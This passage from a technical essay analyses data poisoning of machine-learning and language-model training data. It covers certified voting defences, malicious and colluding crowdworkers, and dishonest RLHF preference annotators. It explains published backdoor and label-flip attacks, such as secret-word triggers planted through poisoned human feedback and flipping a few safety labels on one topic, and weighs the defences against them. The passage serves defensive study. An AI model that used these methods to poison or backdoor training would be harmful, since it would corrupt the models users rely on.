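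In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with about a billion parameters on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 training examples, about 0.5 per cent, to switch the result of the vote to a different valid tool. The result was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

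Longer answers are harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models with one to four billion parameters on human preference data, split into 20 parts. Against nine poisoned examples, simple voting could certify on average no more than half a token against every possible change. For a specified harmful answer, it could guarantee that the attacker would not force a matching token until about the eighth or ninth. In a separate test with 10 per cent of the preference data poisoned, far more than the certificates cover, voting cut the success rate of a known attack from as much as 49 per cent to below 6 per cent. An attacker who designed the poison with the vote in mind might do better.

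All these certificates cover fine-tuning data and assume the pretrained model is trustworthy. Extending them to pretraining would take a very large amount of data. To withstand 250 added documents, the defender needs a lead of at least 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model among them would give each about 520 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

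Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. The voting certificate still applies to a triggered input if the defender calculates the lead when that input arrives. But published success rates come from ordinary test inputs, so they do not show how often triggered inputs will have a large enough lead. A trigger might also fool models trained on clean data, in which case their agreement would not show that the answer is right.

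### Matching the promise to the goal

The guarantee a defender needs depends on which inputs the attacker wants the system to get wrong, how common those inputs are, and whether the attacker can write them. A bound on average error is enough for a group of inputs if the bound, divided by the group's share of all inputs, is still an acceptable error rate. For rarer targets, the defender needs a guarantee about individual inputs. If the attacker can write the inputs, that guarantee has to hold for every possible input, and the system needs a fallback, such as human review, for inputs it cannot certify.

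| What the attacker wants | Promise to ask for | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| More errors overall | A bound on average error | A learner with a guarantee under the chosen corruption model |
| Errors on a known group with share g | Average error below g times the error rate the group can accept | The same, if the bound is small enough; otherwise certificates for the group's inputs |
| Errors on ordinary inputs of the attacker's choice | A bound on targeted error | Splitting and voting, with error of order dη, for simple classes; certificates for individual predictions elsewhere |
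| One behaviour whenever a trigger appears | A certificate that holds for any input, checked as the input arrives | Robustly reliable learning for simple classes; splitting and voting for networks |
| One specific harmful output from a language model | Validity | Splitting and voting on the fine-tuning data |

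## Malicious crowdworkers

Crowdworkers label emails, images or documents in small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. A customer usually sends each item to several workers and combines their answers. Workers can change the labels but not the items, so one of the label-noise models should fit them. The right model depends mainly on who chooses each worker's items and whether malicious workers coordinate.

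### Who the bad workers are

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to complete a survey that included two simple attention checks. At least one check caught 432 of them. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 answered everything properly. Five experts sorted the remaining 665 workers into types, and some workers fitted two:

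- Fast deceivers want the money quickly, so they paste the same text everywhere or type gibberish. They made up nearly 60 per cent of the workers who failed a check.
- Rule breakers ignore part of the instructions, for example by giving two keywords when the task asks for five. About 65 per cent of the imperfect workers who passed both checks were of this type.
- Smart deceivers follow the formal rules but enter worthless content, such as "one, two, three" as keywords. They were about 13 per cent of the 665, and some took special care not to trip the checks.
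- Gold-standard preys answer properly but fail a check through inattention (about 6 per cent).
- Ineligible workers do not meet the task's entry conditions (about 2.5 per cent).

None of these types of workers want the data to be wrong, but Gadiraju and colleagues warn that nobody can tell a worker's intention from the answers alone.

Bots are now rare outside MTurk. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automated agents in 11 to 16 per cent of MTurk responses and at most 1 per cent of responses elsewhere. The agents behaved more like scripted bots than like language models.

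Estimates of how often crowdworkers use AI for their answers vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a privacy survey in mid-2025 and suspected that under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific and over 80 per cent on MTurk had used AI to help with written answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1 per cent of the submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted ones. This estimate is lower partly because it covers every kind of task, and it misses help from other chatbots. Customers paid for 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for tasks whose instructions were known to forbid AI.

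Workers who use the same chatbot also share its mistakes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones, and about a third of those 44 had seen suspiciously similar answers from different workers.

### Five labels per email

Suppose a company has 1,000 emails to label as spam or legitimate. It collects five labels for each and uses the majority label. Honest workers are always right, and bad workers supply 20 per cent of the 5,000 labels.

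If the bad workers guess, each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least three of an email's five labels are wrong is 0.9 per cent, so the company ends up with about 9 mislabelled emails.

If the bad workers are saboteurs who always give the wrong label, and the platform assigns emails at random, each label has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority label is then wrong on 5.8 per cent of emails.

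If the bad workers collude and choose which emails to label, they can corrupt many more. They have 1,000 labels to place and need only three to win the vote on an email, so they can corrupt 333 emails, or 33 per cent.

Buying more labels per email helps only when emails are assigned to workers at random. With eleven labels per email, randomly assigned saboteurs corrupt 1.2 per cent of the majority votes, but colluders who choose their emails corrupt 37 per cent. If colluders supply a share q of the labels, with q below one half, and each email gets an odd number r of labels, they can corrupt a share 2qr/(r + 1) of the emails. This share approaches 2q as r grows, because colluders need only just over half the labels on each email they attack.

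### Why random routing matters

Random routing gives every label a 20 per cent chance of coming from a bad worker, regardless of the email's content. As with the hostile annotator who receives a random tenth of the emails, the result is Massart noise, here with a bound of 0.2. The majority votes also have Massart noise, with a bound of 0.058. The same bounds hold for workers who share a faulty chatbot, if they supply 20 per cent of the labels. If they supply 80 per cent, as on MTurk in Xu and Malkin's survey, the majority vote repeats the chatbot's mistake 94 per cent of the time.

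When workers choose their own emails, the flip probability on the 333 attacked emails is one, and only agnostic noise fits. The 2η guarantee for ERM is then a worthless 67 per cent if the company trains on the majority votes, and 40 per cent if it trains on the individual labels. Majority voting helps these attackers because it discards the correct labels that honest workers gave to the attacked emails.

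Several features of real platforms weaken the routing argument:

If honest workers mislabel an email with probability e, its flip probability can reach q + (1 − q)e. With q = 0.2, this exceeds one half when e is above 37.5 per cent, so emails that confuse many honest people fall outside the Massart model.

**Heavy users.** The cap depends on the share of labels that bad workers supply, which can be much larger than their share of the workforce. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima examined four public datasets in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023). In two of them, workers who answered more tended to be less accurate, and some who answered a great deal did no better than chance. Limiting the number of labels per worker keeps bad workers' share of the labels close to their share of the workforce.

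If workers can decline an email and immediately get another, a saboteur can keep skipping until the right target comes up. This amounts to self-selection, even though the platform assigns emails at random.

Massart noise doesn't fit workers who collude, but emails still get a majority of bad workers at random. The malicious noise model therefore fits the votes, provided the colluders label each email before they see later ones. The error floor for deterministic learners is then about 6.1 per cent.

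Suppose the platform sends 500 copies of one spam campaign to the same five workers as a single job. The chance of a bad majority is still 5.8 per cent, but if it happens, all 500 labels are wrong. The company should route each copy separately or count the whole job as one example.

### How Dawid and Skene estimate reliability

A majority vote gives a careful worker and a guesser equal weight. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model instead gives each worker a fixed confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each answer given each true label. It assumes that workers err independently given the true label. For spam filtering, the share of spam and the share of legitimate mail that a worker labels correctly determine the whole matrix.

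If these numbers are known, Bayes' rule gives the most probable label. In the simplest case, where the two classes are equally common and a worker has the same accuracy a on both, each vote has a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). A worker with 90 per cent accuracy has a weight of 2.2 and one with 60 per cent has 0.4, so a single 90 per cent worker outvotes five 60 per cent workers. A worker who guesses has a weight of zero. A worker who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other class.

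In practice the company knows neither the accuracies nor the true labels, so it estimates both with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Take the majority votes as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Estimate each worker's confusion matrix by comparing their answers with the current guess.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each email is spam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

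In the five-label example, random saboteurs agree with the first guess on 18 per cent of their emails and honest workers on 97 per cent, so their weights are about −1.5 and 3.6 respectively. The next round then labels every email correctly, even those that only saboteurs labelled.

Colluders who choose their emails defeat the method. They win the vote on every email they label, so they appear perfect, while the honest workers appear only 83 per cent accurate. Colluders can also hide under random routing if they tell each other which emails they have received. They can then lie only on emails that at least three of them received and label the rest correctly. They still corrupt 5.8 per cent of emails, and their records look better than the honest workers'.

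The table gives the share of emails that end up with the wrong label, assuming every worker labels many emails.

| Who supplies 20% of the labels | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Guessers | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| Saboteurs, randomly assigned | 5.8% | 0% |
| Colluders, randomly assigned, who lie only where they have a majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Colluders who choose their emails | 33% | 33% |

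Estimating the matrices also requires at least on the order of K² labels per worker for K classes, according to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024). That is few labels for two classes, but on the order of 10,000 for 100 classes.

### Attacks on aggregation

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, used the same principle to attack the Dawid and Skene method. Their attack chooses the hostile workers' labels to maximise the number of changed results plus the reliability that the method assigns to those workers. In effect, the hostile workers agree with honest workers on items they cannot overturn, and use the trust they gain to overturn the items they can. They were assigned items at random but knew every honest worker's labels.

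One test used 2,134 photographs of smiles, which workers had sorted into genuine and posed, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27 per cent of the workers were hostile, the attack changed nearly half the results. Hostile workers who always contradicted the honest ones had little effect. Two hostile workers who gave 250 labels each together changed more than 10 per cent of the results, or about one result for every 2.3 labels they gave. On a set of tweets with 20 labels each, the attack changed no more than about 2 per cent of the results.

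Random routing kept hostile workers' share of the labels on a typical photograph to about 27 per cent, yet nearly half the results changed. Weighting votes by estimated reliability can give hostile workers more influence than their share of the labels, and honest workers may also have disagreed about many smiles. The Massart bound from routing therefore applies to individual labels and simple majority votes, but not to reliability-weighted votes.

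Numerical ratings are more vulnerable, because an extreme rating can move an average a long way. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked a dataset in which 38 workers had rated emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The method for combining ratings gave more weight to workers who stayed close to the consensus. When 10 per cent of workers were malicious, or about four people, the average error rose to 93.69. Even if all four rated the same text, they could move a plain average of the resulting 14 ratings by at most 57 points, so the weighting must have amplified the attack.

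Hostile workers can disguise themselves without seeing other people's answers. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple disguise in which they know only their own tasks and answer some of them correctly to build trust.

### Defences that allow arbitrary workers

Some defences assume that honest workers follow the Dawid and Skene model but assume almost nothing about the others. Several first measure how often each pair of workers agrees. If two workers err independently with accuracies a and b, they should agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of two-class items. Two workers with 60 per cent accuracy should therefore agree on only 52 per cent of items, so if they agree on 95 per cent, they are probably copying each other or using the same tool.

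Second-moment detection extends this idea to full confusion matrices. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, show that honest workers' agreement rates with everyone else follow a pattern with at most K² dimensions. Their algorithm splits workers into two groups by whether they fit this pattern, then needs either one trusted worker or an honest majority to tell which group is honest. With a trusted worker, five honest workers could in principle be enough for a two-class task, however many hostile ones there are. The theory assumes that hostile workers do not see the honest workers' answers, so it does not cover the attack by Miao and colleagues.

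Robust rank-one completion uses a simpler model in which each honest worker has a single accuracy a. Let s = 2a − 1, so a worker who guesses at random has s = 0 and a perfect worker has s = 1. After rescaling, the agreement rate of two honest workers equals the product of their s values. A table of these products has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of every other row. A hostile worker can corrupt only their own row and column.

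In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) estimate a worker's s by dividing each entry in that worker's row by the current estimate for the other worker in that entry. They discard the F highest and F lowest results, average the rest and repeat. This recovers the honest workers' accuracies if no worker shares tasks with more than F hostile workers and the network of shared tasks is well enough connected. Random routing also helps, because it produces a well-connected network and keeps hostile workers out of central positions.

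Both methods depend on averages over many items, so they can miss a targeted attack. Colluders who mislabel 1 per cent of their emails change their agreement rates by only about a percentage point. The methods would rate them as excellent workers and weight their votes heavily.

For numerical ratings, Fang and colleagues split each item's raters into groups, take a weighted average within each group and use the median of the group results. Hostile workers have to control about half the groups to move the median far. The method substantially reduced the damage in Fang and colleagues' tests.

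Peer prediction is meant to make honest work pay better than dishonest work. A simple scheme scores two workers by how often they agree on the same email, minus how often their answers match on different emails. If half the mail is spam, two honest workers with 90 per cent accuracy score 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Two workers who always answer "legitimate" score 1 − 1 = 0. But colluders can choose a shared rule unrelated to spam, such as marking an email as spam if its subject begins with a letter from A to M. They always agree on the same email and match about half the time on different ones, so they score about 0.5 and earn more than the honest workers.

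A few trusted labels can close this gap. When workers are scored against trusted labels instead of each other, the colluders score 0 and an honest worker scores 0.4. The company can check a small group of workers this way, then score everyone else against those who passed. However, this changes only what the company pays, so it will not deter a saboteur who earns more from someone else.

### Gold questions

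A gold question is an item whose answer the company already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Gold questions catch guessers well, because a guesser has about one chance in a million of getting 20 two-class questions right. A worker who lies on a random 1 per cent of emails has an 82 per cent chance of passing all 20. A worker who lies only about one bank's mail passes every time, unless the gold questions include mail from that bank.

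Colluders can also learn to recognise gold questions. If every ordinary email goes to five workers, an email that six colluders have seen must be a gold question. They can then answer it correctly and lie elsewhere. An outsider may be able to buy the same information. *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* reports experiments in which about a third of workers were willing to pass on potentially sensitive information from another customer's task, and higher pay doubled that number.

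The company can avoid this by showing each gold question no more often than an ordinary email, which means writing many more gold questions. Alternatively, it can have an expert relabel a random sample after the workers have finished, so that they have no gold questions to recognise. The sample will include each kind of mail they attacked in proportion to how common it is, so rare targets need extra checks.

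Strict use of gold questions also discards good data. A company that removes everyone who fails one check would lose useful answers from workers like the gold-standard preys in Gadiraju and colleagues' study.

### If most bad workers are lazy

The evidence suggests that most bad crowdworkers want easy money and don't want to harm the data. More than 70 per cent of the 665 workers whom Gadiraju and colleagues classified were fast deceivers or rule breakers. Planning for saboteurs may therefore seem excessive.

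Treating every bad worker as a saboteur overstates the noise. If guessers supply 19 per cent of the labels and saboteurs supply 1 per cent, then with random routing each label has at most a 10.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and majority votes are wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If saboteurs supplied the full 20 per cent, majority votes would be wrong 5.8 per cent of the time.

The small hostile group still matters when workers choose which emails they label. Colluders with 1 per cent of the labels can win the vote on 16 of the 1,000 emails, which could be every message from one sender. The safe choice of noise model therefore depends on the hostile workers, even though lazy workers account for most of the noise rate.

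Lazy workers can also violate the Massart model, even if no spammer pays them. Someone in a hurry may pick the shortest emails and mark them all as legitimate. If enough workers do this, most short spam will have the wrong label.

The share of hostile workers may not stay small, because outsiders can pay workers to misbehave. A researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* thinks the problem is broader than chatbots and includes coordinated human fraud.

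Randomly routing items to workers and limiting the number of labels per worker guards against both groups, and it costs little for a company that controls the assignment. The company can then set the Massart bound by adding an allowance for hostile workers to the ordinary error rate found in an audit. If workers pick items from an open queue, the company should use the agnostic noise model instead. Random routing protects only against a hostile minority in a mixed pool, so it helps little when a whole labelling firm is dishonest. Sabotage by contractors is also harder to detect when ratings have no single correct answer.

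## Dishonest preference annotators

In September 2026, a contractor who had rated answers for various AI companies told the news site 404 Media that they sometimes paid no attention and chose an answer at random, and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the model. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were rating too (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

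A contractor who labels some pairs of answers at random and sabotages others calls for two noise models. The random labels fit random classification noise, because every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled. The contractor decides which pairs to sabotage, so the sabotage needs a different model. It fits Massart noise if the company assigns pairs at random, and agnostic noise if the contractor can choose which pairs to label.

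### From choices to a trained model

A preference annotator sees a prompt with two answers and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score r. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this training.

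The reward model rests on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training fits the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B and no other data affects their scores, the fitted gap is log(70/30), or 0.85.

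The formula does not depend on who is choosing. The gap is 0.85 whether every annotator would pick A seven times in ten, or 70 annotators always pick A and 30 never do. The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as chance, so it cannot distinguish a determined faction from many hesitant annotators.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same assumption without a separate reward model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, set out the derivation. For any scores r, the language model that RLHF aims for multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales, where β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives

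r(answer) = β log(model's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

### Four kinds of annotator

Careless annotators do the least harm when they choose at random. If they supply 20 per cent of the labels, the flip rate is 10 per cent, as with crowdworkers who guess. A 70–30 split in favour of response A becomes 66–34, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but A is still preferred. Shortcuts do more harm, because the errors are concentrated on certain pairs. Someone who always picks the longer answer makes all their mistakes on pairs where the shorter one is better, which is Massart noise if pairs are assigned to annotators at random. Annotators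 who all consult one chatbot also produce Massart noise, as long as they are a minority on every kind of pair. One contractor told Cox that supervisors had caught a great many people using AI in a group of thousands.

Ideological annotators report what they really think, but their errors, if they are errors, all favour the same side on the same topics. Massart noise fits them only if the correct label still has a majority once honest disagreement is also counted. If honest annotators split 60–40 on a pair, a faction that always votes for the less popular answer can produce a tie with only a sixth of the labels. The company also has to decide whose preferences count as correct. If a faction makes up 40 per cent of annotators but 20 per cent of users, the problem is a skewed sample, and recruiting or weighting annotators differently will help more than any noise model.

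Paid or colluding annotators choose their targets and coordinate, so agnostic noise is the right model if they can change only labels. Agreement checks already miss crowdworkers who lie only on a narrow topic, and they are even weaker for preference data because honest annotators often disagree.

Some annotators also write the prompts. Rando and Tramèr (2023) note in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that in the public dataset Anthropic released in 2022, the same annotator chose each prompt and ranked its two answers. A hostile annotator who does both controls inputs as well as labels, so no label-noise model fits. If one person wrote the prompt and another ranked the answers, a hostile ranker would control only the labels.

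Users who vote on a live product write their own prompts instead of being assigned them. They add rows to the dataset and can test the current model before voting, so adaptive additive contamination fits best. The corruption budget depends on how many honest users vote. If 1 per cent of a million users vote once each, an attacker who casts five votes from each of 200 accounts supplies 1,000 of the 11,000 votes, or 9 per cent, with 0.02 per cent of the accounts. Rando and Tramèr warn that preference data may become harder to curate if developers feed in such votes automatically.

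| Annotator | Controls | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, choosing at random | Labels | Random classification noise, at half their share of the labels |
| Careless, using a shortcut or a shared chatbot | Labels | Massart noise, if the company assigns pairs at random |
| Ideological | Labels | Massart noise under random assignment; agnostic noise if they pick their pairs |
| Paid or colluding | Labels | Agnostic noise |
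| Paid or colluding, writing prompts | Prompts and labels | Additive contamination |
| Users voting on a live product | Prompts and labels | Adaptive additive contamination |

### Eleven flips in a thousand pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and 20 of them concern chest pain. In each of the 20, only one answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and honest annotators always prefer that answer. An attacker flips 11 of these labels, which is 1.1 per cent of the dataset. The labels now favour the dangerous answer by 11 to 9. If the reward model learns about chest pain only from these pairs, the fitted reward of the ambulance answer minus that of the dangerous one is log(9/11), or about −0.2, so the dangerous answer scores higher. Random flips at the same overall rate would change 0.22 of the 20 labels on average.

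An attacker needs fewer flips when honest annotators disagree. If honest annotators had preferred the ambulance by 14 to 6, five flips would have produced the same 9–11 split, at an overall flip rate of 0.5 per cent.

Several variants of DPO promise robustness to bad labels. One of them, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that chance flips each label with a known probability ε. It replaces the usual loss with

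[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on clean labels, like the corrected loss for classification. On the chest-pain pairs, it makes the split slightly worse. The correction turns the 9–11 split into 8.98–11.02 with ε = 1.1 per cent, and into 7.5–12.5 with ε = 30 per cent. It discounts the minority labels because, under random flipping, many of them would be accidents, but here they are the honest ones.

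### What published attacks needed

Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They poisoned part of Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, which has about 42,500 conversations, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on it. With 0.5 per cent of the conversations poisoned, or 212, the smaller reward model ranked the safe answer higher on only 42.5 per cent of prompts containing the word, down from 73 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

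Getting the backdoor into the finished language model required poisoning about 5 per cent of the preference data, ten times as much as getting it into the reward model. The attacker cannot label the answers that the language model writes during reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores them. An attack limited to one topic, murder, succeeded at 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and does no quality checks. DPO has no separate reinforcement learning stage, so a developer who uses it may not have the same tenfold margin.

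A marketer might only want a model to mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) achieved this by injecting new preference pairs into two widely used datasets. This is additive contamination, and poison amounting to between 1 and 5 per cent of the original data was enough.

An annotator who can only set labels can also reduce the number they flip. Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5 per cent of labels to make a model's answers longer, then searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. Their method works because a reward model built on n fixed features depends on the labels only through n weighted totals. When the dataset has many more pairs than features, many sets of flips give the same totals, and the attacker can choose the smallest. Across three models, the method reduced the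 number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20 to 30 per cent on one of 160,800, although the attack was also weaker on the larger dataset. For one model, answers grew by 87 per cent instead of 108 per cent. On a dataset with fewer pairs than features, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

Overall quality scores may not reveal a targeted attack. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified 32 safety-related features in a reward model, ranked about 102,000 preference pairs by how strongly they involved those features, and flipped the preference labels of the top-ranked pairs. Flipping a small share sharply reduced the retrained model's safety score but barely changed its score on ordinary chat.

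The theory of these attacks is clearest for log-linear models, which train a single layer of weights on top of fixed features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that flipping a label in log-linear DPO shifts the training gradient, which determines how training moves the weights, by a vector that stays the same throughout training. This vector is β times the difference between the two answers' features. To make training settle on a chosen target, the attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to a particular total. Each vector has a length of at most 2β, so the number of flips must be at least the length of that total divided by 2β. If the vectors are short and point in many different directions, the paper's methods can sometimes show that no set of K flips is enough.

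Their tests on real preference data were small, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. They built each target from a known set of flips, so the tests show that the algorithm can find an attack that exists, but not how often one exists. The same three researchers later tried to reverse everything DPO had learned, on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Flipping 5 per cent of the labels left about two thirds of the required total unmet, and flipping 30 per cent still left between 10 and 17 per cent unmet. Reversing a whole model therefore takes a large share of the data, although 11 labels may be enough to reverse it on one topic.

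*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies an attacker who adds new preference pairs to force a complete target policy on the learner. Its bounds on the number of added pairs might seem more reassuring, because they grow in proportion to the clean dataset. For single-turn conversations and a target reward whose weight vector has length 1, one bound allows about seven poisoned pairs for every clean one.

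But these are upper bounds, so they give a number of pairs that is enough for the attacker, though fewer might also do. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound for DPO, but its formula subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so the bound is negative, and therefore trivial, when there is plenty of clean data. Yang and colleagues describe the result as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset, but it doesn't prove this. These results therefore don't justify treating a large dataset as protection.

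### Trimming the pairs with the most leverage

The fixed shift that helps the attacker also suggests a defence. Flipping a pair's label doesn't change the length of its vector, so the defender can calculate every pair's leverage before training without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes Trim-K, which removes the K pairs with the most leverage, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

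For N pairs and any attack with at most K flips, they prove that

gradient error ≤ cost of trimming clean data + K × δ / (N − K),

where δ is the highest leverage among the pairs that remain. The error is the distance from the gradient that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. If training stays within a bounded region, a limit on this error also limits how far the finished model can move.

Trimming can itself shift the gradient, and the bound on that shift can cancel the benefit of trimming. Suppose 11 of 1,000 pairs have a leverage of 2, the rest have 0.5, and K is 11. Without a defence, the worst attack shifts the gradient by 11 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.022. After trimming, the worst attack shifts it by only 0.0056, but the paper's general formula allows a further shift of up to 0.0275 from the trimming itself. With that formula, the total guarantee is never better than plain DPO's. Trimming provably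 helps only if the defender can show that the high-leverage pairs, when honest, have much the same effect on training as the rest.

The main experiments used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and flipped 30 per cent of them, which the paper describes as a severe stress test. The table gives the distance between each trained model and one trained with DPO on clean data, measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, so lower is better. Some rows add a penalty that keeps the weights close to the reference model. DR-DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model fits badly, and WDPO and KLDPO are designed for a mismatch between annotators and users.

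| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-leverage pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips, true rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
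| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random flips is the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack, even though it is given the exact flip rate in both cases. Under the targeted attack, it produces a model almost four times as far from the clean model as plain DPO does.

Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack it does worse than no defence, because it trims only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the penalty, and trimming reduces the distance from 0.130 to 0.118. WDPO and KLDPO do better, but they end up about as far from the clean model even when nobody attacks.

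At more plausible attack budgets, the defence may harm the model more than the attack does. In tests on 6,000 pairs with 5 per cent of labels flipped, plain DPO stayed closer to the clean model than any method with the penalty did, on all three datasets. The penalised methods clearly did better when 20 per cent were flipped.

The proofs cover only log-linear models. In a full language model, the shift caused by flipping a label changes as training proceeds, so a ranking made at the start can go out of date. The defender also has to know K. If the attacker flips more than K labels, the guarantee no longer holds, and if K is too high, the defender discards good data. Setting K to 48,000 on a clean dataset moved the model by 0.018.

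Leverage also has little to do with subject matter. In the chest-pain example, Trim-K with K = 11 removes the 11 pairs whose answers differ most in their features. If none of the chest-pain pairs are among them, all 11 flips stay in the data.

### Planning for a fixed share of bad labels

Predicting which of two answers an annotator will prefer is a classification problem. If some rule predicts every honest choice, a defender who assumes only that the share of bad labels stays below η can therefore use the agnostic guarantee, which limits the error to 2η. With η at 1.1 per cent, the learned rule can still be wrong on 2.2 per cent of pairs, which could include every chest-pain pair.

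To protect a single topic, a company has to limit how much of it any one person labels. An attacker can't flip 11 of the 20 chest-pain labels without receiving at least 11 of those pairs. If pairs are assigned at random, annotators who supply 5 per cent of all labels receive one of the 20 on average, and the chance that they receive 11 or more is below one in a billion. A company that lets specialists choose medical prompts loses this protection and should instead cap each person's share of every sensitive topic.

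Random assignment isn't available for votes on a live product. The defender can instead use splitting and voting, with the data split by account, so that each account affects only one reward model however many prompts its owner writes. The split hurts rare topics most. If twenty chest-pain pairs are divided among eleven models, each model gets fewer than two on average, and some may get none.

### Paying for honesty

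A company without trusted labels can get careless annotators to read the answers by paying them for agreeing with each other more often than chance would explain, as in the peer-prediction scheme for crowdworkers. The scheme is weak for preferences because honest annotators often disagree. If each picks the more popular answer 70 per cent of the time, two of them agree on 58 per cent of pairs. Chance agreement is 50 per cent when the company shows the answers in random order, so honest work scores only 0.08 per pair. If an annotator values the effort of reading two long answers at 40 cents, the company has to pay at least $5 per point to make it worthwhile. At that rate, colluders who share an arbitrary rule would earn about $2.50 a pair, because they still score about 0.5, as they do in crowdwork.

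Scoring annotators against trusted labels removes the colluders' advantage, but on contested questions it also rewards annotators for guessing the company's view. Annotators with sincere minority views earn more by hiding them, which creates a false consensus in the data.

Annotators may also exaggerate to pull the result their way. Suppose five annotators say how blunt a chatbot should be, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the company uses the average, 5.2, the last annotator can raise it to 9 by answering 28. If the company uses the median, any answer above 5 from that annotator leaves the median at 5, so exaggerating gains nothing. This protection holds for a single scale and for people acting alone, but three colluders out of five can set the median to any value.

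None of these payments would deter the contractor who picked the worst answers on purpose. An accuracy bonus gives that contractor a reason to read more carefully on days when they would otherwise choose at random, but someone who wants to damage the model can give up the bonus, or earn most of it and sabotage only the pairs they care about.

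## People who plant content on the web

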